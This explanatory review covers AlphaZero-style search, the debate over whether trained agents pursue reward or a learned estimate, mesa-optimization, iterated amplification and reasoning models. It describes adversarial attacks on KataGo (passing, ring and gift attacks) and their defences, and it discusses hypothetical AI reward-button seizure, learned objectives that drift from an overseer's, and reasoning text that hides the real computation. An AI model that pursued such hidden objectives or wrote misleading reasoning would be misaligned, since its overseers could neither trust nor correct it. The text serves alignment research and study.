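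| System | What proposes candidates | What scores them | What the policy learns from | What remains at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Tree search guided by the policy | Value head, and the rules when a game ends | The search's visit shares | Policy, value head and search |
| Expert iteration (Hex) | Tree search guided by the apprentice | Random play to the end of the game, later combined with a value network | The search's visit shares | Apprentice, search and, in later versions, value network |
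| STaR | The language model, sometimes with the answer as a hint | A comparison with the known answer | The full text of responses with correct answers | The language model alone |
| Reasoning model (R1-Zero) | The language model, 16 responses per question | Rules that check the answer and format, relative to the group's average | All its responses, with better ones made more likely and worse ones less likely | The language model alone, writing a long reasoning trace |

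## Whether AlphaZero pursues the reward or its learned estimate of it

Researchers disagree about AlphaZero's objective, even though they agree on how the program works and anyone can inspect its search and its scores while it plays. Gwern Branwen, who writes about machine learning, thinks AlphaZero pursues the reward, which is winning the game. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks it plans towards its learned value function. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, denies that the system as a whole directly optimizes the reward.

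Whether AlphaZero pursues the reward or its value function's estimate of it matters most when the estimate is wrong. More computation should remove the errors if the program pursues the reward, but if it pursues the estimate, more computation could make it better at reaching positions that the value function overrates.

### Branwen's case for the reward

Branwen starts from the search tree, where a simulation that reaches the end of the game uses the real result instead of an estimate. As the tree grows, more simulations reach the end. With enough simulations, the tree would contain the entire game and every branch would end in a real result, so the value head's estimates would no longer matter.

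On this view the network is a cache, a store of approximate answers to searches that would take too long to repeat. Adding a cache to a function makes it faster without changing which function it computes, and Branwen thinks the same is true of adding a network to a search. The training method doesn't matter either, because the search would still look for a win if programmers found the weights with an evolutionary algorithm. The value head also learns its estimates from the reward.

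His evidence is how such programs play. A Go program that is ahead often gives up stones or territory to make its win safer, and one that is behind takes big risks. Suppose one move leads to a win 95% of the time, usually by a single point, and another leads to a win 85% of the time, usually by twenty points. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the moves average 0.9 and 0.7, so the program plays the first. A program trying to maximize territory would probably play the second.

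This is good evidence against crude proxies such as territory or captured stones. But it doesn't separate the reward from a learned estimate of the reward, because a value head that has learned to predict wins would lead to the same choice. Go programs already played this way before they had value networks, when they continued each simulation with quick, partly random moves until the game was over. Those programs scored moves by the results of the simulated games, while AlphaZero mostly uses its value head's predictions.

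### Turner's case against it

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. An agent can collect a lot of reward without having this preference.

Turner's example is an AI that learns to put away trash, with a person pressing a reward button each time it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. If the AI later works out that the button changes its behaviour, Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about getting the button pressed.

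The fact that training selects for agents that get high reward doesn't show that those agents pursue reward. If an agent gets the reward exactly when it reaches a goal, selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal, and for anything else that always accompanies the reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but most humans care more about other things.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on a policy that maximizes reward. Turner replies that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world. The proofs tend to require that the agent try every action at least once, and an agent that did so would quickly kill itself.

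Turner later added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy without using a model of the world to plan ahead. This excludes AlphaZero, which does plan ahead. Turner also accepts in the essay that a system can be an explicit reward maximizer, and gives the example of AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions by their expected reward across all computable environments and that no real computer could run.

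Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputes the argument even for model-free systems. He replied that a policy that picks whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one that just tries to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. That can only happen where the reward depends on something other than completing the task. In Go, the program is rewarded only for winning, so ordinary games can't show who is right.

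In later exchanges with Branwen, Turner has argued that the lesson covers AlphaZero too. In his view, training a network to predict results and then searching over its predictions doesn't make the combined system directly optimize the reward. The system might optimize something that accompanied the reward in training, such as winning, capturing pieces or something stranger. Turner would call the reward AlphaZero's target only if most of the optimization came from search on the reward itself, and he points out that AlphaZero still plays very well without any search.

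That test is hard to apply because there is no obvious way to divide the credit between the reward and the learned estimate. Search adds 2,130 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's raw policy, which is a large gain, but most of that search compares scores from the value head rather than the reward itself. The raw policy got strong by imitating earlier searches, and some of the simulations in those searches did reach real game results.

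### Byrnes's case for the value function

Byrnes notes that the scores AlphaZero uses while planning nearly always come from the value head, except when the game is about to end. If planning means looking ahead for futures that score well, AlphaZero plans towards a high value estimate.

He expects that advanced AI will have to work the same way. For example, an AI might have a vague but promising idea for a new kind of microscope. It is hard to see how anyone could write a reward function that scores such a half-formed plan, but a learned value function could at least assign it a number.

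Branwen argues that training brings the value function closer to the reward, so the difference disappears. Byrnes thinks this depends on the environment. He doesn't expect it in a world that keeps changing, has far too many actions to try, and allows irreversible mistakes. Go has fixed rules, and a player who loses can start another game, so it should be close to the best case for Branwen's argument.

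### What the policy head learns

All three positions concern the reward and the estimate of it, but the policy head trains on the search's visit shares, so it learns which moves are worth searching. These are usually good moves, but a move can be worth searching at length without being likely to win. For example, a sacrifice might usually fail but occasionally win outright, and the network might recognize the pattern without being able to tell which case it is facing. A good search would examine the sacrifice every time but rarely play it.

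DeepMind found a similar effect with the first AlphaGo. A policy trained only to imitate human experts worked better inside the search than one trained further to win games, even though the second policy was the stronger player on its own.

The policy head's target therefore only partly reflects which moves win. It also contains information about how to allocate a search budget, which has no use when the raw policy plays without search.

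### Three meanings of "objective"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several things.

| Meaning of "objective" | What it is in AlphaZero | Who relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| What training selects for | Accurate predictions of game results and of the search's visit shares, with a win as the reward | Branwen, in arguing that the estimates derive from the reward |
| What the search maximizes now | The average score in the tree, minus a penalty for departing from the policy | Byrnes, and Turner in objecting to Branwen |
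| What the search would maximize without limits | The result of the game under perfect play | Branwen, in the convergence argument |

The search maximizes an exactly defined penalized average score, and the share of visits each move receives approximates the solution. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes this solution as the set of shares at which every move has the same total of average score and exploration bonus. Each visit shrinks the bonus of the move with the highest total, so the totals gradually even out.

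The approximation is close. If the scores stay fixed, *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* shows that no move's share differs from the ideal by more than

$$\frac{|A|-1}{|A|+N}$$

where *|A|* is the number of legal moves and *N* the number of simulations. For a chess position with 35 legal moves, that is about 4 percentage points after 800 simulations. Scores don't really stay fixed, and when the search discovers a strong new line, it may need many more simulations before the visit shares reflect it.

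Byrnes is nearly right about what the search maximizes at any given moment, but his description omits the policy's influence on the search and the actual game results that sometimes enter the average.

### From the opening to the endgame

How much those real results count depends on the stage of the game. Let *f* be the share of a move's simulations that reach the end of the game, *z̄* their average result, and *v̄* the value head's average estimate in the rest. The move's score is then

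$$Q = f\,\bar z + (1-f)\,\bar v$$

In the opening, *f* is zero for almost every move, so the score is entirely the value head's estimate. In a simple endgame, *f* can approach 1, and the score is then almost entirely the reward.

If the value head rates a move that loses by force at 0.9 and the best alternative at 0.2, the search prefers the losing move as long as its tree contains no finished games. Once 37% of that move's simulations end in a real loss, scored as −1, its average falls to 0.2, and further losses push it below the alternative. With the same weights, the program therefore follows the estimate on move 10, when the search reaches no finished games, and the reward on move 70, when it reaches enough of them to change the choice.

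Suppose that after training, someone edits the rule for finished games so that giving checkmate counts as a loss, but leaves the weights unchanged. In the opening, AlphaZero would play normal chess and head for a conventional win, because the value head would still rate conventionally strong positions highly. One move from checkmate, the search would find that mating scores −1 and choose another move. By Turner's definition, AlphaZero would be a reward optimizer near the end of the game but not at the beginning. With unlimited search, it would play the new game perfectly from the first move.

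Unlike AlphaZero's, MuZero's search relies on the network's predictions even for finished games, so after the same edit it would keep giving checkmate until someone retrained it. More search would bring it closer to the best play according to its learned model, whether or not that model was right. Branwen's convergence argument therefore doesn't apply to MuZero, although its search is much like AlphaZero's.

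### How long convergence can take

For AlphaZero, the argument is about a limit, and it took years to prove that the limit exists. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced UCT, an ancestor of AlphaZero's search rule, and claimed that it finds the best move in the long run. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) points out that this claim depended on a condition that is unlikely to hold, and proves convergence for a version that replaces UCT's logarithmic exploration bonus with a polynomial one.

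Convergence can also take extremely long. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) gives a simple problem that shows why. A player walks down a corridor of *D* steps and at each step can either leave with a prize or continue. The prize for leaving shrinks from just under 1 to 0 along the way, but the prize at the far end is exactly 1. At first, everything the search finds favors leaving early.

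Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, worked out what happens with AlphaZero's search rule when the policy gives both actions equal probability. Before the search reaches the far end even once, it needs at least

$$2^{\,2^{\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\rfloor}}$$

simulations, where *c* is half the exploration constant. For a corridor of 20 steps and *c* = 2, this comes to 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. (The paper prints an even larger number, 2²⁰⁴⁸, apparently because the arithmetic used natural logarithms.) A program that tried every path in turn would need about a million.

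Real games are probably much easier to search than this example. The result also doesn't apply to a search that avoids revisiting finished positions, and a policy that strongly favoured walking on would get the search through the corridor quickly. But that last point fits poorly with Branwen's analogy, because a cache is only supposed to save time, and here the network would determine whether the search ever finds the best line.

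More search doesn't even guarantee steady improvement on the way to the limit. In the 1980s several researchers studied artificial games in which looking further ahead leads to worse decisions. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) recounts that Nau and colleagues later found the effect strongest when a game has many legal moves, the values of nearby positions aren't very similar, and the evaluator gives only a few distinct scores. The effect isn't widespread in real games, but it occurs in certain parts of chess and in some variations of the board game Kalah.

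### The attacks on KataGo

The best practical test of the convergence argument comes from KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which combines a network and a search as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs to beat it. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict replies but could not access its weights.

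The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the computer rules, then passed too, which ended the game. This worked only against KataGo with little or no search. At eight simulations (visits) per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%, although a version that needed more computation because it simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88%. A simple programmed rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

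Wang and colleagues repeated the training against KataGo with that rule in place, and the new attacker found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The attacker lets KataGo build a large group of stones in a ring, slowly surrounds the ring, and captures it. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search. It won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, where KataGo plays well above the best human level. It still won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, where each KataGo move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

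More search clearly helps against the attacker, but the gain is small for the compute it takes. Using about 2,400 times as much search reduced the attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%. The two highest search budgets had only 50 games each, so the drop from 82% to 72% between them could be chance, but the overall decline is too large for that.

People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The researcher even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

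For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. Averaging scores over the tree can't cancel out these errors in the way Silver and colleagues describe, because nearly every position beneath the current one contains the same ring, and the value head's estimates for them are all wrong in the same direction.

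The policy may make this worse. Its influence at the root almost vanishes after ten million visits, when the penalty weight is about 0.0003 if the exploration constant is 1. But most positions deep in the tree get only a few visits, so the policy still largely determines which replies the search considers there. Even an enormous search can fail to explore a capturing sequence if the policy assigns it a low probability.

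### How the defences fared

In December 2022 KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed the program's training so that some games, at first 0.08%, started from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used just 32 visits. But after more training against the improved networks, the attacker started winning again with a slightly different ring.

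Wu, posting as lightvector, explained why progress was slow in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread named after the researcher who played the attack by hand. The network had improved mostly in positions a few moves from the capture. Over successive versions, the learning would have to spread backwards to earlier positions, where the outcome is already decided but still far away. This is roughly the correction that Branwen describes. But it began only after people supplied the positions, because self-play hardly ever produces them. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a program reaches very few of them by playing against itself. So part of Byrnes's worry about exploration applies even to a game with fixed rules.

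In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences. They attacked later KataGo networks that had trained on hand-picked ring positions. They also trained their own version of KataGo over nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. Finally, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. Some of the win rates come from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, and from *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website.

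| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| None (2022 network) | Ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training (May 2023) | Retrained ring | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
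| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| More attack positions in training (May 2024) | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
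| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 512 | 81% | *Iterated adversarial training* |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New ring | 4,096 | 4% | *Iterated adversarial training* |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker from the training | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

Each adversarially trained defender learned to beat the attacks it had trained on but lost to new ones. The new attackers usually took much less computation to train than the programs they beat. The one that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender was trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

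The defences did improve the network's estimates, and this made search far more effective, as one would expect if the program needs both. Against the nine-round defender, the new ring attack almost stopped working at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack still won most games against the undefended network at ten million.

The vision transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same weaknesses. KataGo's developers announced stronger networks in March and April 2026, too late for either study to include, so these win rates may not hold for the current program.

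### Mistaken estimates and different goals

Errors in the evaluator can therefore decide games at any search budget that people actually use, and even ten million visits per move don't reliably correct them. This is a serious problem for using the convergence argument to predict how a real program will behave. Branwen has replied to the KataGo results that programs without search tend to be even more vulnerable, and the win rates are consistent with his claim, so the problem is not a reason to do without search.

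The attacks don't show that KataGo has an objective other than winning. A program that aims to win but misjudges the position will allow the same capture as a program that aims at something else. The value head outputs a single number, and an error in it could reflect either a false prediction about who will win or a learned preference for some feature that usually accompanies winning.

One way to tell whether a program pursues the reward or its learned estimate is to check how it plays when its search reaches the real result. The passing attack comes close to such a test, because two passes end the game and even a short search can find the loss. A little search was enough to weaken the attack, so the passing looks like a mistake that search corrected. If the program had preferred to pass in such positions, it would have kept doing so however much it searched.

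The ring attack is a less clear case. KataGo's estimate does become accurate as the capture approaches, but this typically happens about 40 or 50 moves before the game ends, when few simulations can have reached a finished game. The correction must therefore come mostly from the value head's learned estimate of the position after the capture, which is correct, rather than from the reward.

Byrnes's description best predicts what KataGo will do here, because someone who expects the program to choose moves with high value estimates, rather than winning moves, will foresee the blunder. Branwen's description is better for predicting endgames and the direction in which more search pushes the program. Turner is right that searching over a learned evaluator isn't the same as searching on the reward, but in AlphaZero and KataGo the real result overrides the evaluator whenever the search can reach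 it.

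## Whether a policy without built-in search should acquire its own objective

A policy that runs without a search program may never compare options by a score, in which case it has no mesa-objective. Researchers debated whether training would lead such a policy to develop its own search, mostly on theoretical grounds and before reasoning models existed.

Hubinger and colleagues described conditions under which they expected models to learn to search. Beren Millidge, who wrote Conjecture's essay on direct and amortized optimization, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave reasons to expect less learned search. Paul Christiano proposed using AlphaGo Zero's training loop to build capable systems that keep a person's aims. His proposal works only if the policy doesn't pick up other aims during training.

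### Two places to do the optimizing

Hubinger and colleagues assume that doing well on a hard task takes some minimum amount of optimization, which they measure in bits. Each bit halves the set of options, so singling out one option among 1,024 takes ten bits. Training can supply these bits in advance by tuning the policy, or the policy can supply them by searching when it meets a new case.

In tic-tac-toe, a policy can learn to play perfectly without search because a few simple rules are enough. Chess and Go allow so many continuations that most games soon reach a position that never came up in training. Training has to produce habits that work across all such positions, while a search only has to find a good move in the current one.

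The paper applies this to a deep Q-network (DQN), a network that learns to predict the value of each action and has no built-in search. Hubinger and colleagues think that if a DQN could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to do something like a tree search internally. They assume limited computation, since an impossibly large network could just memorize the best move in every position.

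The raw policies of AlphaZero and Leela play decent chess, but that doesn't settle whether a policy without built-in search should acquire its own objective. These policies learned from the output of a search program, and their ratings don't show how they choose moves.

### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues sketch the trade-off with a simple model. An environment contains *N* kinds of case, and each needs a completely different policy. Training has *P* bits of optimization to spend. The policy can add *x* bits of its own by searching whenever it meets a case, but training must first spend *f(x)* bits to build a search that strong. What remains goes into tuning the policy, divided among the *N* kinds of case. If training picks the *x* that gives each case the most optimization in total, then

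$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

The paper doesn't specify *f*. If, for example, *f(x)* = *x*² and *P* = 100, the total is highest at *x* = *N*/2 until *N* reaches 20, when *x* is 10 and building the search uses up the whole budget.

| Kinds of case (*N*) | Best *x* | Tuning per case | Total per case | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 24 | 26 | 25 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
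| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

Training has to develop the search only once, and every case then benefits, whereas tuning for one case doesn't help the others. Search is barely worth having with 4 kinds of case, but it doubles the total with 20.

This result depends heavily on assuming that the cases have nothing in common. If the 20 kinds fall into 4 families, and one policy works for a whole family, then *N* is effectively 4 and the best *x* drops from 10 to 2. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that *N* is vague, because an environment can be divided into cases at several levels. The cases in real tasks have a lot in common. For example, a knight that attacks two pieces at once wins material in many chess positions, and a policy can learn that pattern once instead of separately for each position.

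The model also assumes that the effort needed to build a search doesn't depend on *N*, on the grounds that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. Critics replied that efficient search exploits the structure of the problem. For example, finding the longest path through a network of one-way links is easy if the network has no loops but very hard in general. If every kind of case needs its own adaptations, the effort may rise in proportion to *N*. The best *x* then no longer depends on *N*, as long as the budget can cover that effort.

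My choice of *x*² matters too, because it makes a weak search very cheap.

Gradient descent changes weights gradually, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search algorithm may not help at all until much of it is in place. Suppose that setting up any search takes an extra 50 bits. With 10 kinds of case, the best search then gives a total of 7.5 bits, compared with 10 from tuning alone, so training should not build a search. Search becomes worthwhile only with 15 or more kinds of case.

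Finally, the policy has limited time to run. If it has time for only 3 bits of search, *x* stays at 3 no matter how diverse the environment becomes. The model also doesn't specify what the search would optimize for.

### Compression, memory and built-in search

Besides diversity, the paper's conditions include compression, because training tends to favour simpler policies. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a general path-finding algorithm. Strong enough pressure for simplicity could therefore produce a policy that can solve any maze, even if training used only one.

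A policy is also more likely to learn search if it has memory, because saving intermediate results and returning to them gives it more time to finish a long computation. A penalty on running time makes learned search less likely, since it favours good habits learned during training. Tasks that involve people may also encourage search, because people often plan, and a model that can reason about planning might use the same ability to plan for itself.

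The move from AlphaZero to reasoning models changes most of these conditions in favour of learned search. Reasoning models lack the programmed search that reduced AlphaZero's need for a learned one. Their tasks range from algebra to programming, and they are first trained on human writing. The reasoning trace also gives them a memory that AlphaZero's network did not have. When R1-Zero wrote a response of 32,768 tokens, its network ran 32,768 times, each time with access to everything it had written so far, before training scored the result. By the 2019 criteria, a reasoning model is much more likely than AlphaZero's network to be a mesa-optimizer. The argument from compression is weaker, because today's models have room for many heuristics.

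### Millidge's case for amortized policies

Millidge argues that a policy trained with reinforcement learning is normally amortized, meaning it generalizes from solutions that earned reward in the past instead of searching for the one that would score highest now.

With unlimited computation, a direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortized one would find the best statistical estimate of the solutions in its data, which may not include a good one. In Conjecture's example, someone asks a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to align AI. The model's data contains no real textbook from 2100, so even a perfect model of today's text would write what people today would write under that title. More computation would improve the imitation, but it wouldn't make the science correct.

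This argument is weaker when the system generates its own data, as AlphaZero and R1-Zero did. One reader of the essay objected that a developer with enough computation would use it to generate more experience. The data could then contain the solutions a direct optimizer would have found, including harmful ones, and an amortized policy would learn those too. The objection makes Millidge's view much less reassuring, though the policy could still be choosing without comparing options.

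Millidge also doubts that a network can run a powerful search internally. One run through a standard network, called a forward pass, has a fixed number of steps and no loops, while tree search has to repeat and branch many times. AlphaZero's 800 simulations depend on one another because each uses the visit counts left by the earlier ones. A single pass might compare a few options side by side, but it couldn't carry out a long sequence like that. The essay mentions a possible small-scale exception, which is that language models can learn to solve linear regression problems from examples in their input, perhaps by running an iterative algorithm internally. Some readers replied that nobody really knows what architecture a search requires.

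The limit on a single pass matters less for a language model that writes at length, because every token it writes becomes input to later passes. Millidge therefore treated search across passes as a separate possibility. He thought such a search would be hard to form in ordinary text prediction, where a model would have to hide extra information in its words. But he noted that scratchpads, where a model writes down intermediate work, are meant to pass information forward. Reasoning models have such a scratchpad, so his argument counts against a large search inside one pass but leaves open a search spread over thousands of passes.

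### Why heuristics may beat search

Shah objects that search is inefficient compared with heuristics (learned rules of thumb), and he expects training to select strongly for efficiency. A model with 10¹⁵ operations to spend can't consider 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might consider ten plans or a million and choose the best, but then the main difficulty is coming up with good plans to compare.

In the toy model, singling out one plan among 10¹⁰⁰ takes 332 bits, and comparing a million plans supplies only 20 of them. The other 312 have to come from whatever proposes the plans. Comparing plans can still be valuable. If their quality follows a bell curve, a model that judges them accurately and picks the best of just 100 gets one that is on average 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical plan.

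In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov develops the argument that search takes too much computation, in response to the claim that compression favors search. A short program can take a long time to run. One of the shortest ways to sort a list, for example, is to shuffle it at random until it happens to be in order, which is extremely slow. Gradient descent adjusts a computation of fixed size, so a search gains little from being short, and it uses up computation that could have gone into better heuristics. Vendrov allows for exceptions, such as randomly generated mazes, which have few regularities for heuristics to exploit.

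In the extreme case, search works and no known heuristic helps. One example is a made-up game in which a player adds A or B to a string, a cryptographic hash function scrambles the result, and after ten turns the player wins if the first bit is 1. Guessing wins half the time, while trying all 1,024 sequences will almost certainly find a win. People who expect heuristics to be enough reply that they mean realistic tasks, but they haven't managed to define "realistic". Mathematics and programming seem to fall between this game and tasks where heuristics are enough. They have plenty of patterns to learn, but a hard proof or bug can still require trying things out.

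John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks this argument relies on too narrow an idea of search. Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates many candidates and returns the best one, while Wentworth uses it for any general method that takes in a problem and returns a solution. Good methods of this kind examine few candidates. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, helps decide which way to try first, and the same trick works for any destination. A general search can also break a problem into parts and call itself on each. Shah replies that if a system only ever pursues one goal, training will probably build in shortcuts that work only for that goal.

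The exchange also raises a problem for the idea of a mesa-objective. Suppose a policy contains a general search that works on whatever problem it receives, much as an employee can organize a conference one week and find housing for visitors the next. The search then has no lasting objective, and Shah asks what the mesa-objective of the whole system would be. If there is one, it must be in whatever decides which problems to work on. A reasoning model that looks for a proof after one prompt and a software bug after the next could easily work this way. Finding a search in its trace would show that it can pursue an objective, but not that it keeps the same one across tasks.

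A policy can have a goal of sorts without any search. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference, and Vendrov says his argument doesn't rule out learned control of this kind. Shah is also concerned about systems that don't search, because he expects that a system's abilities may carry over to new situations while the intended goal does not, whether or not the system fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer.

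### What reasoning models change

After OpenAI released o1, some commenters found Shah's argument ironic, since the leading models had started to spend large amounts of computation on reasoning that looks like search, in which they try an approach, check it, and switch to another if it fails. This is a fair objection to the premise that training selects strongly for efficiency. R1-Zero's reward didn't penalize length, so within the length limit, a response that was ten times longer but slightly more likely to be right had a higher expected reward.

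The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim about what happens inside one forward pass. It also doesn't show that the long traces are searches in the sense of comparing approaches by a score. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* describes o1 as one long chain of thought, although its launch led people to think that it actively used some sort of search. A model can write "let me try another way" because it has estimated that its current approach will probably fail, or because successful solutions in training often changed course at a similar point. It compares approaches by a score only in the first case.

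The reasoning text may not record the computation that produces the answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a 2024 New York University study in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning. A model could therefore write text that reads like a search while computing its answer some other way, or carry out a real search that leaves little sign in the text.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argues in *o1 is a bad idea* that training of this kind revives an older worry, because the more a model's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the closer developers get to having to specify exactly the right values to avoid a catastrophe. Millidge associates the same worry with direct optimizers, but Demski's argument doesn't require the trained model to search, because training itself searches for whatever earns the reward.

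### Christiano's use of AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero's training as a loop that converges on a policy that search can no longer improve. He suggests that if developers could replace the tree search with a way of improving a policy that also preserved its aims, the same loop might produce a very capable system without anyone having to specify a reward function that covers everything people care about.

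The resulting scheme is called iterated distillation and amplification. It begins with a person, *H*, and a model trained to imitate that person, *A*₀. In the amplification step, the person works with many copies of the model. To run someone's affairs, for example, one copy might schedule meetings while another balances the budget, and the person combines their work. In the distillation step, a new model learns to produce the group's decisions directly:

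$$A_{t+1} = \text{Distill}\big(\text{Amplify}(H, A_t)\big)$$

If the person uses two copies of the model each round and the first model contributes nothing, the model after *n* rounds imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 people after ten rounds. OpenAI explains that expert iteration reinforces an existing training signal, such as wins in Go, while iterated amplification builds up a signal for tasks that start without one.

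The scheme assumes that distillation preserves alignment. The new model has to behave as the group would have, without acquiring an optimization process that aims at something else. Hubinger and colleagues describe that possibility, so the scheme can't be used to argue that it won't happen. Amplification has to preserve alignment too, and critics doubt that a group of well-meaning assistants is automatically safe, since together they could carry out an algorithm that none of them understands. But one commenter on Christiano's post singled out safe distillation as the hardest part. Christiano once gave the basic strategy perhaps as high as a 50% chance of eventually working for state-of-the-art agents.

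AlphaGo Zero is weak evidence for the assumption. Its policy never fully caught up with its search, so distillation lost something, and Elo ratings don't measure whether it also added anything. Vendrov doubts that AlphaZero's raw policy searches, but suggests it might fail in unfamiliar positions much as a search would, because it learned to imitate one. A distilled policy could therefore inherit the effects of an objective without representing the objective. Go also has a safeguard that most tasks lack. Every game ends with a winner, so a policy that drifts from good play eventually loses.

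Reasoning models use part of Christiano's idea. In 2017 he suggested amplifying a policy by letting it update a "cognitive workspace" many times to "think longer", which describes a reasoning trace well. He hoped that this would make a nearly aligned policy both smarter and more aligned. But R1-Zero's training relied on an answer key, so it is closer to expert iteration and had no overseer whose aims it could preserve. The distillation assumption matters again when developers train a new model on an older one's filtered responses, as DeepSeek did with R1. Even if the older model's aims were good, matching its text wouldn't guarantee that the new model shared them.

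### Where the predictions differ

The views lead to different expectations about what researchers should find. The efficiency argument here is Shah's and Vendrov's.

| Question | Hubinger and colleagues | Millidge | Efficiency argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is inside a strong chess network trained without MCTS? | Something like a tree search | Mostly amortized knowledge, with little room for search in one pass | Many heuristics, perhaps with a comparison of a few options |
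| What happens as the network gets larger? | More search, because more complex algorithms fit | Possibly more search | Less search, because more heuristics fit |
| What does a long reasoning trace add? | Memory, which favours search | A place where search could form across passes | More steps, with most of the work still in proposing good ones |
| What happens in unfamiliar situations? | Competent pursuit of the mesa-objective | Behaviour that stays close to the training data | Abilities that may carry over without one clear goal |
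| What happens if someone edits a goal represented inside the network? | The search pursues the new goal | Little, unless a search has formed | A partial change, because many heuristics still fit the old goal |

Christiano's scheme also predicts that, if distillation preserves aims, a distilled policy should make the choices its overseer would have made, even in situations that training didn't cover. A policy that has acquired its own objective could match the overseer throughout training and then depart from it in a consistent direction. Random errors would instead suggest imperfect imitation.

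The question about network size best distinguishes the views, because two of them predict opposite trends. The most direct test of whether a policy has an objective is to edit an internal goal, but researchers would first have to find one.

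## Whether networks trained on chess and Sokoban learn to search

Hubinger and colleagues expected that a network playing chess well without a search program would plausibly need something like a tree search inside it. Researchers have since looked for one in networks trained on chess and on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. What they found depends on which of these a network has to do to count as searching:

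- **Representing a future move:** the network holds information about a move it will make later and uses it to choose the present one. This is look-ahead.
- **Comparing futures:** the network works out two or more continuations, and its choice depends on how they differ.
- **Choosing by a represented objective:** something inside the network scores the continuations, and the scores decide the choice.

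A driver on a familiar route may expect the next turn without comparing routes, and a network could look ahead in the same way. To be a mesa-optimizer, it would have to do everything on the list.

### A transformer trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues tested how well a network can play chess without a search program. They took 10 million games from the chess website Lichess and had the chess engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict these evaluations. To play, the program runs the network on every legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

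| System | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero with 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Stockfish 16, as used for the training data | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest model reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess. Memorization can't explain this, because new games soon reach positions that aren't in the training data.

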